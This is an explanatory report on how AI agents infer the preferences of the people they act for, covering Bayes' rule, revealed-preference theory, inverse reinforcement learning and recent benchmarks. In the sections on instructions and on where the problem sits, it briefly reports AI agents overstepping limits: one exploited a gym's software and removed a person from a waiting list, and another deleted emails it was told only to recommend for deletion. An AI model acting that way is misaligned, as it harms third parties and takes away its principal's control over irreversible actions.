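# How AI agents learn the preferences of the person they act for, and where inferred preferences go wrong

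## Principals, agents and preferences

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions on a person's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text and waits, an agent searches, books, pays and sends messages until it reaches the goal the person set. People usually state the goal briefly, but reaching it takes many steps, so the agent has to settle many details that the person never mentioned. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but did not think to rule out. If the ticket is nonrefundable, she bears the cost.

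The agent's search may have worked correctly, but the agent didn't know how much money a shorter journey is worth to the traveller. Preference inference means estimating such facts from what a person does and says, so that an agent can act sensibly in situations its instructions don't cover.

The *principal* is the person an agent acts for. An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions for a principal. This report calls a travel agent or an estate agent a human agent. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome over another, all things considered. For example, a traveller prefers a faster, more expensive flight to a slower, cheaper one if she ranks it higher after weighing the fare, the fatigue and whatever else matters to her. A *signal* is anything the agent can observe that bears on the principal's preferences, such as a past booking, a correction or a sentence in an email. The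 agent never observes preferences directly, so it estimates them from signals.

### What people now hand over

Agents of this kind are already on sale. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes systems that compare prices with a user's learned preferences and willingness to pay, then buy with stored payment details. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched personal agents called "dots", whose tasks include scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements, budgeting and writing code (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). According to OpenAI's Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot learns its user's preferences and way of thinking as the two work together. Since November, some dots have also been able to pay for purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which was at first open to Pro subscribers in the United States and has a security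 check on every purchase (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases (The Indian Express, *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*), which would let the agent complete more transactions without asking the user.

People use agents less than the product pages suggest. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that outside agents booked four Uber rides in one week. Afar's *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* cites a survey in which 2 percent of leisure travellers would let an autonomous agent book their ticket, although nearly half of air passengers in a much larger survey had used AI to plan trips and search for flights. People delegate searching more readily than buying. The Indian Express describes a study of hundreds of millions of interactions with Comet, a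 browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity, between July and October 2025. Users gave the agent mundane work such as editing documents, searching for products and managing account settings. They were early adopters, so the study is a poor guide to what the wider public would delegate.

The agent's estimate of a person's preferences matters even when that person must approve the final choice. A traveller who confirms a purchase sees only the one or three itineraries that the agent picked from dozens. Genasci Smith and colleagues make a similar point about disclosure, noting that a consumer may never see the options the agent passed over.

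### What a preference is not

In ordinary speech, "what she wants" can mean a choice, an instruction, a passing desire or an interest as easily as a preference. These usually agree, but an agent runs into problems when they differ.

A choice is the selection of one option from those available. Suppose that last year the traveller asked for a fast flight, found that it had sold out, and took a slow one, which is now in her booking history. She ranked the fast flight higher, wanted it more and would have been better off on it. Only her choice favours the slow flight, because the fast one was unavailable.

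An instruction tells the agent what to do, but it can be too brief to reflect the person's past choices, wishes or interests. "Cheapest" can select a flight with a long layover even if the traveller has never chosen such a flight, doesn't want to sit in an airport overnight and gains nothing by it. The Indian Express reports a more extreme case from Australia, in which a man asked his agent, which ran on the open-source program OpenClaw, to help him move up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent exploited flaws in the gym's software, made reservations weeks before bookings opened and removed a person ahead of him from the list. He had asked for a better place in the queue but had not authorised the agent to get it by any means.

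People can recognise their own passing desires more easily than an agent can from a message log. After a delayed connection and a bad night, the traveller may feel a strong urge to abandon the trip, even though she still prefers going to staying at home, has told nobody to cancel and would soon regret cancelling. An agent that cancelled the return leg because of her irritated texts would be acting on the urge rather than on her preference.

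A person's interest is what is in fact good for her, and she may knowingly prefer something else. Suppose long flights hurt the traveller's back. She knows this but wants the $300 for something else, so she tells the agent to buy the slow flight, as she would have done herself. Her instruction matches her preference, but the faster flight is in her interest. The distinction matters because proposals for regulating agents often refer to interests. Genasci Smith and colleagues want companies that build and deploy agents to have a legal duty of loyalty, which would require them to act in users' best interests within the scope of the delegated task. The proposal is aimed at companies that steer users toward their own products, but a broader reading could allow an agent to override the traveller's instruction and book the faster flight to spare her back.

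The definition of a preference does not settle every case. Ellis and Huang point to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to near-term costs and rewards. For example, someone books a 6 a.m. departure a month ahead to save money, then pays to change it the night before. It may be unclear which choice expresses the true preference. When it is, evaluators have no agreed answer to check an agent's estimate against.

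### Two flights and one unknown

A small numerical example makes the problem exact. The agent has found two itineraries from Melbourne to Washington. Flight A costs $1,000 and takes 38 hours. Flight B costs $1,300 and takes 26. Let *w* be the number of dollars the traveller would pay to shorten her journey by an hour. The full cost of a flight to her is then its fare plus *w* times its length in hours, and she prefers the flight with the lower full cost. B is better when

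1,300 + 26*w* < 1,000 + 38*w*,

which simplifies to 12*w* > 300, or *w* > 25. In words, B saves twelve hours for $300, a price of $25 an hour, and it suits anyone who values an hour at more than that.

The agent does not know *w*. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose *w* can only be 10, 40 or 100, and the agent at first considers each equally likely.

| *w* (dollars per hour) | Full cost of A | Full cost of B | Better flight |
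|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,380 | $1,560 | A, by $180 |
| 40 | $2,520 | $2,340 | B, by $180 |
| 100 | $4,800 | $3,900 | B, by $900 |

If the agent had to buy immediately, with no further information, B would be the better choice. It is the right flight for two of the three possible travellers, and across all three it leaves her better off by $300 on average. That average gain comes entirely from the last row, the traveller who values an hour at $100, because the gain and the loss in the other two rows cancel exactly. An agent's best choice can therefore depend on a possibility to which it gives only one chance in three.

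The example omits the airline, the number of stops and the arrival time, which all matter to real travellers, and it ignores the difference between an hour asleep on a plane and an hour on an airport bench. But the trade-off it describes is realistic. When Afar tried Muse, Meta's agent, on a search for flights to Cancún, it offered one option that saved money but had a tight layover and another that allowed more time on the beach. Muse explained the trade-off and asked whether the traveller was ready to book. An agent that buys without asking has to assign a value to *w*, even if only implicitly.

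### Bayes' rule

Signals are useful because they shift the agent's estimate of *w*. The standard account of how far they should shift it is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. It begins with a *prior* belief, the probability that the agent gives to each possible preference before the signal arrives. For each preference one then asks how likely the signal would be if that were the true one. Multiplying the two numbers, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the updated belief, or *posterior*. With *s* for the signal:

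P(*w* | *s*) = P(*s* | *w*) × P(*w*) / P(*s*)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(*s*), the overall probability of the signal, rescales the result. The agent then chooses the option that is best on average under the updated belief.

Suppose the agent finds, in the traveller's mail, a receipt for an overnight coach on a route that also has a fast, more expensive train. Suppose further that 90 percent of people with a *w* of 10 would have taken the coach, 25 percent of those with a *w* of 40, and 10 percent of those with a *w* of 100. Each value of *w* began with the same probability, so the updated probabilities stand in the proportions 90 to 25 to 10. Rescaled, they come to 72, 20 and 8 percent. The average value of *w* falls from $50 to $23.20, just under the $25 at which B starts to pay, and the agent should now buy A. (Comparing the average with 25 is enough here because B's advantage,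 12*w* − 300, rises in a straight line with *w*.)

One coach receipt has reversed the decision, but flight A is ahead by only about $22 on average. There is still a 28 percent chance that A is the wrong flight, and if the traveller's *w* is really 100, choosing it costs her the equivalent of $900.

The posterior from Bayes' rule is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The 90, 25 and 10 percent were made up for the example, and in practice they have to come from some theory of how people with given preferences behave. If that theory is poor, the posterior will be poor even when the arithmetic is correct. The prior also leaves out travellers whose *w* is 30, so no number of receipts will lead the agent to infer that value. An agent built on a language model may not carry out this calculation at all. For such agents, Bayes' rule is best treated as a benchmark. It gives the belief that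 a sound reasoner would reach from the same prior and the same signal, which can be compared with what the agent did.

### Where the problem sits

Economists study a related problem, the *principal-agent problem*, which arises when one party acts for another but has aims of its own and knows or does things that the other cannot observe. An estate agent, for example, may prefer a quick sale to a high price. Ellis and Huang describe a new form of the problem, in which the agent needs no preferences of its own and the misalignment arises because the principal cannot fully put hers into words. The older form persists. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite Amazon's shopping agent, whose users receive no information about how it weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. Such an agent might estimate *w* perfectly and still recommend the wrong product if it favours Amazon's own.

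In AI research, this problem is part of *value learning*, which aims to have AI systems learn what people value instead of giving them a fixed objective. An agent told to "minimise the fare" has a fixed objective, while one that estimates *w* and chooses the flight accordingly is doing value learning on a very small scale.

Some errands fail for reasons unrelated to the person's preferences. In the Cancún test, Google's Gemini agent took 21 minutes to find a $767 fare, while the same company's question-and-answer search found one $138 cheaper in under ten seconds. The agent searched badly, and a better grasp of the traveller's tastes would not have helped. Genasci Smith and colleagues also recount how a security researcher at Meta told her OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. The agent deleted emails from her inbox, even though her instruction contained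 all the information it needed.

An agent has three sources of evidence about the part that does depend on preferences: the traveller's choices, such as her earlier bookings; her feedback, as when she rejects or changes a proposed itinerary; and her statements, from a one-line request to a page of standing instructions.

Inference from this evidence goes wrong in four main ways. First, the same behaviour may fit several preferences. A run of slow, cheap flights could mean that she places little value on her time, or that she dreads missing a tight connection. Second, the agent may not know a decisive fact, such as that her employer is paying for this trip. Third, her preferences may have changed since the agent learned them. The coach receipt may date from when she was a student, and she may now have a salary and a small child. Fourth, the agent may act on its estimate instead of her request.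 In the example above, an agent using the equal prior alone would favour flight B, although she asked for the cheapest flight.

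## Learning from a person's choices

An agent with access to a traveller's inbox and card statements can read years of her purchases before she gives it any instructions. Economists have asked what such records reveal since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed to rebuild the theory of consumer behaviour on purchases alone. The existing theory explained demand by utility, which nobody could observe, and Samuelson hoped to free it from "any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in Isaac's lecture notes). In his theory, a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. A preference inferred from choices in this way is called a *revealed preference*.

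### When choices are consistent

Samuelson added a condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which a shopper who reveals a preference for one bundle over another should not reveal the opposite on a different day. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition from pairs of bundles to longer chains (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019, *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*). Both men assumed an economist could observe what the shopper would buy at every possible set of prices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out what follows from a finite list of purchases, which is all an agent ever has.

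His theorem uses a condition now known as the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any other bundle that would have cost no more that day. It reveals a strict preference if the other bundle would have cost less. Under GARP, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle *x* to bundle *y*, no purchase may reveal a strict preference for *y* over *x*.

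Suppose the traveller takes two city breaks. On the first, a hotel night costs $100 and a restaurant meal $50. She buys four nights and two meals for $500, although two nights and four meals would have cost $400. On the second, a night costs $50 and a meal $100. She buys two nights and four meals for $500, although four nights and two meals would have cost $400. On each trip she turns down the bundle she chooses on the other, even though it is $100 cheaper than the one she buys. Someone who prefers more to less and ranks the bundles the same way on both trips would not make both choices.

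Afriat proved that a record without such cycles always fits some utility function. In the version that Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises it. To rationalise the list, the function must give each chosen bundle at least as high a number as every other bundle the shopper could have afforded that day. The proof also shows how to build the function. One looks for a number *u*ₜ for each purchase *t*, and a positive number *λ*ₜ, such that for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*

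*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

Here *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ) is how much more bundle *x*ₛ costs than bundle *x*ₜ at the prices of purchase *t*. The number *u*ₜ stands for the utility of the bundle bought, and *λ*ₜ for the utility of one more dollar at that moment. A computer can quickly find such numbers or show that none exist. If they exist, the utility of any bundle *x* is the smallest value of *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ *p*ₜ · (*x* − *x*ₜ) across all the purchases.

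### What a consistent record licenses

The theorem allows an agent to treat a consistent shopper as if she were maximising a utility function, and to use one that fits her choices, but it doesn't show that the function is hers. Several works stress this, including *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which points out that many different utility functions may fit the same finite data. Suppose that on each city break the traveller had instead bought more of whatever was cheaper, two nights and six meals on the first and six nights and two meals on the second. Each bundle would have cost $700 on the other trip, more than the $500 she spent, so she never turned either one down. Afriat's inequalities then have solutions that rank either bundle higher, as well as solutions that rank them equally.

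Passing the test is also weak evidence that the shopper has stable preferences. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, ask what share of all possible spending patterns would satisfy GARP. In their illustration with two purchases, the share is about 82 percent for two goods and about 95 percent for three. For a fixed number of purchases, it approaches 100 percent exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices stay within bounds and keep varying. A shopper violates GARP only if she tilts her spending toward particular goods, and when there are many goods, most ways of dividing a budget put only a little on each. A supermarket history covers thousands of products, so someone who filled her basket at random would probably pass.

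Even an accurate record of choices omits what the chooser believed. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, points out that a person can prefer *x* to *y* and still choose *y* because she is wrong about which options she has. Choices can also depend on what else is available. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the basket out of politeness, but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, although her preferences are ordinary. An agent that recorded only that she declined the apple might infer that she dislikes apples and stop buying them for her.

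One can treat the guest's choices as consistent by describing her options more fully, so that taking the last apple and taking one of two fruits count as different options. Hausman warns that if every change of context creates a new option, no choice can contradict another, and the axioms can't be used to test consistency. Someone has to judge which differences it is reasonable to care about, and they can't tell that from a purchase history.

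The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some economists treat preferences as only patterns in choice, while their opponents hold that preferences are states of mind that combine with beliefs to produce choices. An agent that only had to predict a person's next purchase could use the first view, but an agent that buys on her behalf needs the second, because the first would count a flight she booked by mistake as the flight she preferred.

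Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that households often fail tests like GARP, and that economists therefore model a household as several people who bargain, each with their own preferences. An agent reading a shared card statement should expect the same problem. Economists can also measure how badly a record fails, using the critical cost efficiency index, which *Revealed Rationality* describes. The index equals 1 for a record that satisfies GARP and falls as the contradictions become more expensive. It is 0.8 for the two inconsistent city breaks, because the contradiction disappears if a purchase reveals a strict preference only over bundles costing less than 80 percent of what the traveller spent. The index measures the size of her apparent mistakes, but an agent also needs to know how likely they were to apply Bayes' rule.

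### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists encountered the same problem in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and the system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell reversed this task in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it.

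The reversal makes it possible to learn from sequences of actions as well as single purchases. Ng and Russell described the world as a set of states, such as being at home or at the airport, and actions that move a person between them, sometimes with random results. An action that brings no immediate reward can still be worth taking because of the states it leads to. For example, a traveller may get up at four in the morning to catch a cheap flight, even if she doesn't like getting up early. Her behaviour is optimal when, in every state, the action she takes leads to at least as much expected future reward as any alternative. When the rewards are the unknowns, this condition becomes a list of linear inequalities, much like Afriat's.

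A reward of zero in every state always fits the person's behaviour, because every action then leads to the same total and whatever the person did was optimal. Economists had met the same difficulty. Dziewulski and colleagues observe that a constant utility function rationalises every possible dataset, which is why Afriat's theorem requires a shopper who always prefers some slightly different bundle to the one she has. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, among the reward functions that fit, one under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. That rules out the trivial answer, but a wide margin is only a convenient criterion and gives no particular reason to think the chosen function is the right one. The flight example avoided the problem by assuming that each dollar of fare counted as a dollar of cost, whatever the value of *w*.

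Later methods drop the assumption that people never make mistakes. In the Bayesian version, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, the agent starts with a prior over reward functions and assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always. Under that assumption, the zero reward predicts that the person acts at random. If the traveller takes the faster of two flights five times running, the probability of that record is one in 32 under the zero reward and close to one under a reward function that puts a high value on her time. The agent therefore uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief toward the second function.

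The maximum-entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, starts with averages, such as the mean fare and the mean number of hours across the trips a person took. Many probability distributions over trips would produce those averages. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow and so adds no further assumptions about the person. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a trip is proportional to the exponential of its reward. A reward of zero for every trip fits the data only if the person's averages match those of someone choosing trips at random.

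### The noisily rational chooser

The exponential appears in both versions, and it gives the standard model of *noisily rational choice*, in which people usually choose what they prefer and err more often when the options are close in value. Let *V*ᵢ(*w*) be the value of option *i* to a person whose preference is *w*. Then

P(choose *i* | *w*) = exp(*β* *V*ᵢ(*w*)) / Σⱼ exp(*β* *V*ⱼ(*w*)),

where the sum runs over every option on offer. The number *β* is the person's sensitivity to differences in value. At zero she picks at random, and as it rises she picks the best option ever more reliably.

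For the two flights from Melbourne, the value of each is minus its full cost, and B's advantage over A is 12*w* − 300 dollars. The formula reduces to

P(choose B | *w*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(12*w* − 300))).

In this example, the sensitivity is 0.01 per dollar and the agent watches the traveller make her own choice between A and B. As before, it starts by assigning a probability of one third to each value of *w*.

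| *w* (dollars per hour) | B's advantage | Chance she chooses B | Belief after she chooses B | Belief after she chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −$180 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| 40 | $180 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 100 | $900 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.0001 |

If she chooses B, the agent nearly rules out that she values an hour at $10, and its average estimate of *w* rises from $50 to about $68. It learns little about whether she values an hour at $40 or $100, since she would almost certainly have chosen B in either case. Seeing her choose B again on the same terms would hardly help, as the probabilities for $10, $40 and $100 would move only to 0.01, 0.42 and 0.57. Offering her a flight that saved twelve hours for $840, or $70 an hour, would help more, because a $40 traveller would take it about 3 percent of the time and a $100 traveller about 97 percent.

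Choosing A would have been far more informative. The average estimate would fall to about $14, and the agent would nearly rule out $100, because a traveller with that value would choose A only once in roughly 8,000 tries. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one click. If the traveller had pressed the wrong button, she would have to choose B about 46 times on the same terms before the agent again considered $100 as likely as $40. The formula gives large mistakes almost no probability, but people who misread a page or accept a default can make large mistakes as easily as small ones. A modeller can protect against this by adding a small fixed chance of a random choice.

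The agent must either assume a value for the sensitivity or estimate it too. At 0.001 per dollar instead of 0.01, seeing her choose B would shift the agent's beliefs from a third each to only about 0.27, 0.32 and 0.42. An agent that sets the sensitivity too high will read firm preferences into careless choices, and one that sets it too low will need a long history of choices to learn anything.

Laboratory results can obscure how much a method depends on these assumptions. *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints* (2024), for example, uses a bounded-rationality model to simulate people choosing between pairs of robot movements. Simulated choosers are easy to produce and their true preferences are known exactly, but success with them doesn't show how well a method would handle human errors that differ from those in the model.

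### Agents that read the history as text

For an agent built on a language model, the developer can put a person's past orders, emails and conversations into the model's input as text, and the model produces the next action. The model has also learned what people usually want from training on large amounts of human writing, and these expectations act as a prior. Two tests separate what such agents learn about a particular person from what they could have guessed about anyone.

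*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents Preference-based Planning, a test set in a simulated household. It covers 290 preferences, such as washing fruit before cutting it or cleaning surfaces before putting things on them. In each of 5,000 cases, the agent sees three demonstrations of a person doing various tasks, with no label showing which preference matters. It then receives an incomplete instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new scene and has to plan as that person would. The version of the paper for the 2026 EMNLP conference reports results for recent models.

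The researchers score a plan by the number of actions one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn it into the correct one. Their main experiments cover rules about how to handle and place things, where a correct plan averages about 16 actions, and rules about the order of tasks, where it averages about 36. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which received the demonstrations as written action logs, made these errors:

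| What the model planned from | Handling and placement | Order of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations alone | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| The demonstrations, after first stating the preference it inferred | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| The true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 |

For handling and placement, almost all the error disappears once the model has the true preference. The agent could plan well but hadn't worked out what the person wanted. These results support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that agents fail mainly at acquiring preferences. The support is weaker for the order of tasks, where close to half the error remains even when the model has the true preference.

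The middle row shows that stating the preference first removed more than half of GPT-5.5's avoidable error, even though the three demonstrations were the same. So part of the failure comes from planning without first inferring a preference that the evidence already supports. Even a prompt that told models to infer the preference without stating it substantially improved their plans.

Xu and colleagues also measured how often each model named the right preference, with and without the demonstrations. For handling and placement, GPT-5.5 was right 92 percent of the time with them and 82 percent without, so it could guess most of these preferences from the instruction, the scene and its general knowledge. For the order of tasks, accuracy was 78 percent with demonstrations and 19 percent without, so there the model relied on the person's behaviour. A high score can therefore mean that the agent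 has learned about its principal, or that its principal is typical. An agent that guesses typical preferences would make mistakes for someone who keeps eggs in the pantry.

Reading behaviour from video was harder. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which worked from video frames, named 63 percent of the handling and placement preferences and 52 percent of the ordering ones. An agent that works with receipts and emails is in a situation more like GPT-5.5's, since its evidence is already text. But Xu and colleagues supplied the relevant demonstrations, while an agent in use has to find them among everything else it has stored.

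*UserToolBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to those people give commercial agents. The researchers created ten user profiles from anonymised records of real interactions, including details such as budget, travel style and scheduling habits. A simulated user with one of these profiles made requests over a long series of conversations. A second system, which could also see the profile, wrote the correct sequence of tool calls (searches, bookings and other operations an assistant can carry out). The tested model saw the conversation history, the current request and the available tools, but not the profile. If the user asked for a hotel near the airport without giving a budget, the model had to work out the budget from earlier conversations, or ask if the history didn't contain it.

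None of the nine models matched the reference answer on even half of the 799 tasks. The best, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 49 percent. Yin and colleagues also counted how often a model completed the task in any acceptable way. On that looser measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 73 percent, compared with 42 percent on the strict one, and GPT-5.4 scored 68 percent, compared with 32. Many of the models' answers were therefore acceptable ways to complete the task, but not the ones the user would have chosen.

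Part of that gap is unrelated to preferences. Most tasks have a single reference answer, so a model can lose marks for a different plan that would have suited the user just as well. Yin and colleagues found that, across seven models, 41 to 54 percent of failures violated one of the user's constraints, while 82 to 97 percent contained a mistake in the order of steps or in how one step depended on another. Average accuracy was 51 percent on tasks that needed one tool and 25 percent on tasks that needed several. The strict score therefore measures both preference inference and the ability to carry out a long plan.

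Tasks with missing information isolate the inference better, and the models rank differently on them. GPT-5.4 scored highest on these tasks, at 42 percent, although five other models beat it overall. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 58 percent on single-tool tasks but only 20 percent when it had to decide whether to fill a gap from the history or ask. A developer who chooses a model for its skill with tools could get one that guesses badly.

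More history did not reliably help either. A reasoner that followed Bayes' rule with a sound model of the person would, on average, do no worse with more evidence. But GPT-5.4's strict accuracy fell from 52 percent in the first third of the conversations to 31 percent in the last. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 30 to 45 percent on the same tasks, so the later tasks can't simply have been harder for every model. Yin and colleagues suspect that some models rely on old or incidental details in a long record and miss the stable preferences among them.

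## Why the same choices fit many preferences

An agent that watches the traveller book flight A can learn what she wants only by assuming something about how she chooses. The noisily rational model, for example, assumes that she usually picks what she prefers. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concluded that without any such assumption, an agent could not determine a person's preferences at all, even if it knew what that person would do in every possible situation.

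### What she wants and how she chooses

Their argument starts from the premise that a person's behaviour results from two things the agent can't see, her reward function and her *planner*. The planner is the procedure that turns the reward function into actions, including all her skill, bias and forgetfulness. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if together they produce exactly that behaviour.

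The next premise is that many pairs are compatible with the same choices. Here are four that fit a traveller who books flight A, which is $300 cheaper than flight B but takes twelve hours longer. As before, full cost is the fare plus the value of her time.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she books | Better flight for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low full cost, with an hour worth $10 | Picks the best flight | A | A |
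| A high full cost, with an hour worth $10 | Picks the worst flight by her own standard | A | B |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the lowest fare out of habit | A | Neither |
| A low full cost, with an hour worth $100 | Compares fares and overlooks durations | A | B |

More observation would rule out some of these explanations. The competent $10 traveller would take a flight that saves twelve hours for $5, and the creature of habit would not. But a more complex habit would produce that choice too, and some habit can be described to match any behaviour. The perverse traveller, who wants a high cost and always picks the flight she likes least, makes the same choice as the competent one from every list.

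In general, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward function and output that behaviour anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about agents that don't know the reward function. Whatever such an agent does, under some reward function it loses at least half as much as it could lose in the worst case.

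### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Running a compatible planner on its reward function produces the person's behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The pure habit comes close to this minimum, because it consists of the behaviour plus a reward of zero. The description of the perverse traveller is only two minus signs longer than that of the competent one, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a sensible account of someone from its exact opposite.

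Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the habit, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would not single out the sensible account, since the habit would still be about as simple. Results of this kind also depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the right pair is the shortest, but choosing that language would require already knowing the right pair.

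### Assumptions that narrow the field

One remedy is to assume more about human error. The noisily rational model, for example, excludes the perverse traveller. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this remedy but argue that observation alone can't supply the assumptions it needs, which they call *normative assumptions*. These concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Their argument shows that the results of preference inference depend on assumptions somebody has to choose, not that such inference is hopeless. Learning people's biases from data has not removed the need to choose them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

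*Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) assumes that the person is rational but not what she believed or what information she had. Her choices then identify a set of possible preferences, which may be all an agent needs. If every value of *w* in the set is below $25 an hour, the agent can buy flight A without knowing which value is correct. Economists already knew that several models of limited rationality produce the same choices as fully rational ones. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) shows that this holds for its own model even when the attributes of the goods vary. A record with no visible mistakes could therefore still come from someone who never looked at the durations.

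People judge what others want every day and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that humans share normative assumptions. A language model's prior probably includes many of these assumptions, so the model is unlikely to conclude that the traveller hates short, cheap journeys. Shared assumptions help less in deciding whether she values her time at $10 an hour or overlooked the duration, since both explanations are ordinary. The assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and an experiment in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

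The agent can ask the person what she wants, but in this framework her answer is one more action, and it counts as evidence only under the reasonable assumption that people tend to say what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the decision process instead. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat, and she calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. If Alice were a computer program, inspecting her code could show whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. For a human Alice, someone would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

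A more practical reply is that many agents only need to predict. All four accounts in the table predict flight A, so an agent that repeats the traveller's usual bookings can ignore the differences between the accounts. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) makes the same point about imitation, which can succeed with a reward function that doesn't match the person's intentions. The reply fails when the agent has to improve on her choices, as it would for the $100 traveller who overlooks durations, or when circumstances change. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models guarantees a reward function that still recommends the right behaviour once actions have different consequences.

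### The options she considered

A wrong assumption about how a person chooses can mislead an agent even when her choices are sensible. The economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take it if there were also an orange. The noisily rational formula cannot represent her, because it makes the odds between two options depend only on the values of those two options. If she takes a lone apple one time in ten, the odds of apple against nothing are 1 to 9, and under the formula they must stay 1 to 9 when someone adds an orange. But she would then take the apple nearly every time, so no single value for apples fits both dinners. The same problem arises with a traveller who avoids the cheapest fare on every list, whichever fare that is.

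The agent can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapper is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes bright wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

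Suppose the traveller in the flight example saw only flight A and a flight C that costs $1,100 and takes 44 hours. A is cheaper and faster, so choosing it reveals almost nothing about *w*. With the earlier sensitivity of 0.01 per dollar, the agent's average estimate of *w* should move only from $50 to $52.50. If the agent wrongly believes that she also saw flight B, the average falls to about $15, and it assigns a probability of roughly one in 7,000 to *w* being $100.

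Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had, using simulated people crossing small grids that contained lava. They measured regret, the reward lost because of the robot's error. Median regret was zero for all five types of error, since the robot often ended up with the same plan anyway. Average regret was at most about 0.23 for four of the types. In the fifth, the robot's list of options and the person's each held options missing from the other, and the best option was only on the robot's list. Average regret there was 2.06, with a maximum near 25. The person may choose the better of two bad routes in this case, and if that route is the worst on the robot's list, the robot infers that she likes lava.

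They suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst type of error less likely. That would not have helped the traveller, whose agent wrongly counted a flight she never saw among her options. Their lists of options were also mostly random, so the averages don't show how often each error occurs among real shoppers.

### How much a small error matters

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether an approximate one is good enough. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) show that using the wrong model can hurt inference more than the irrationality itself. When the robot's model included the simulated person's actual bias, the bias sometimes helped it infer her reward function. Modelling her as noisily rational regardless of her bias reduced accuracy by far more than accuracy varied from one bias to another.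 For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because she hasn't planned far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the two rewards are about equally good.

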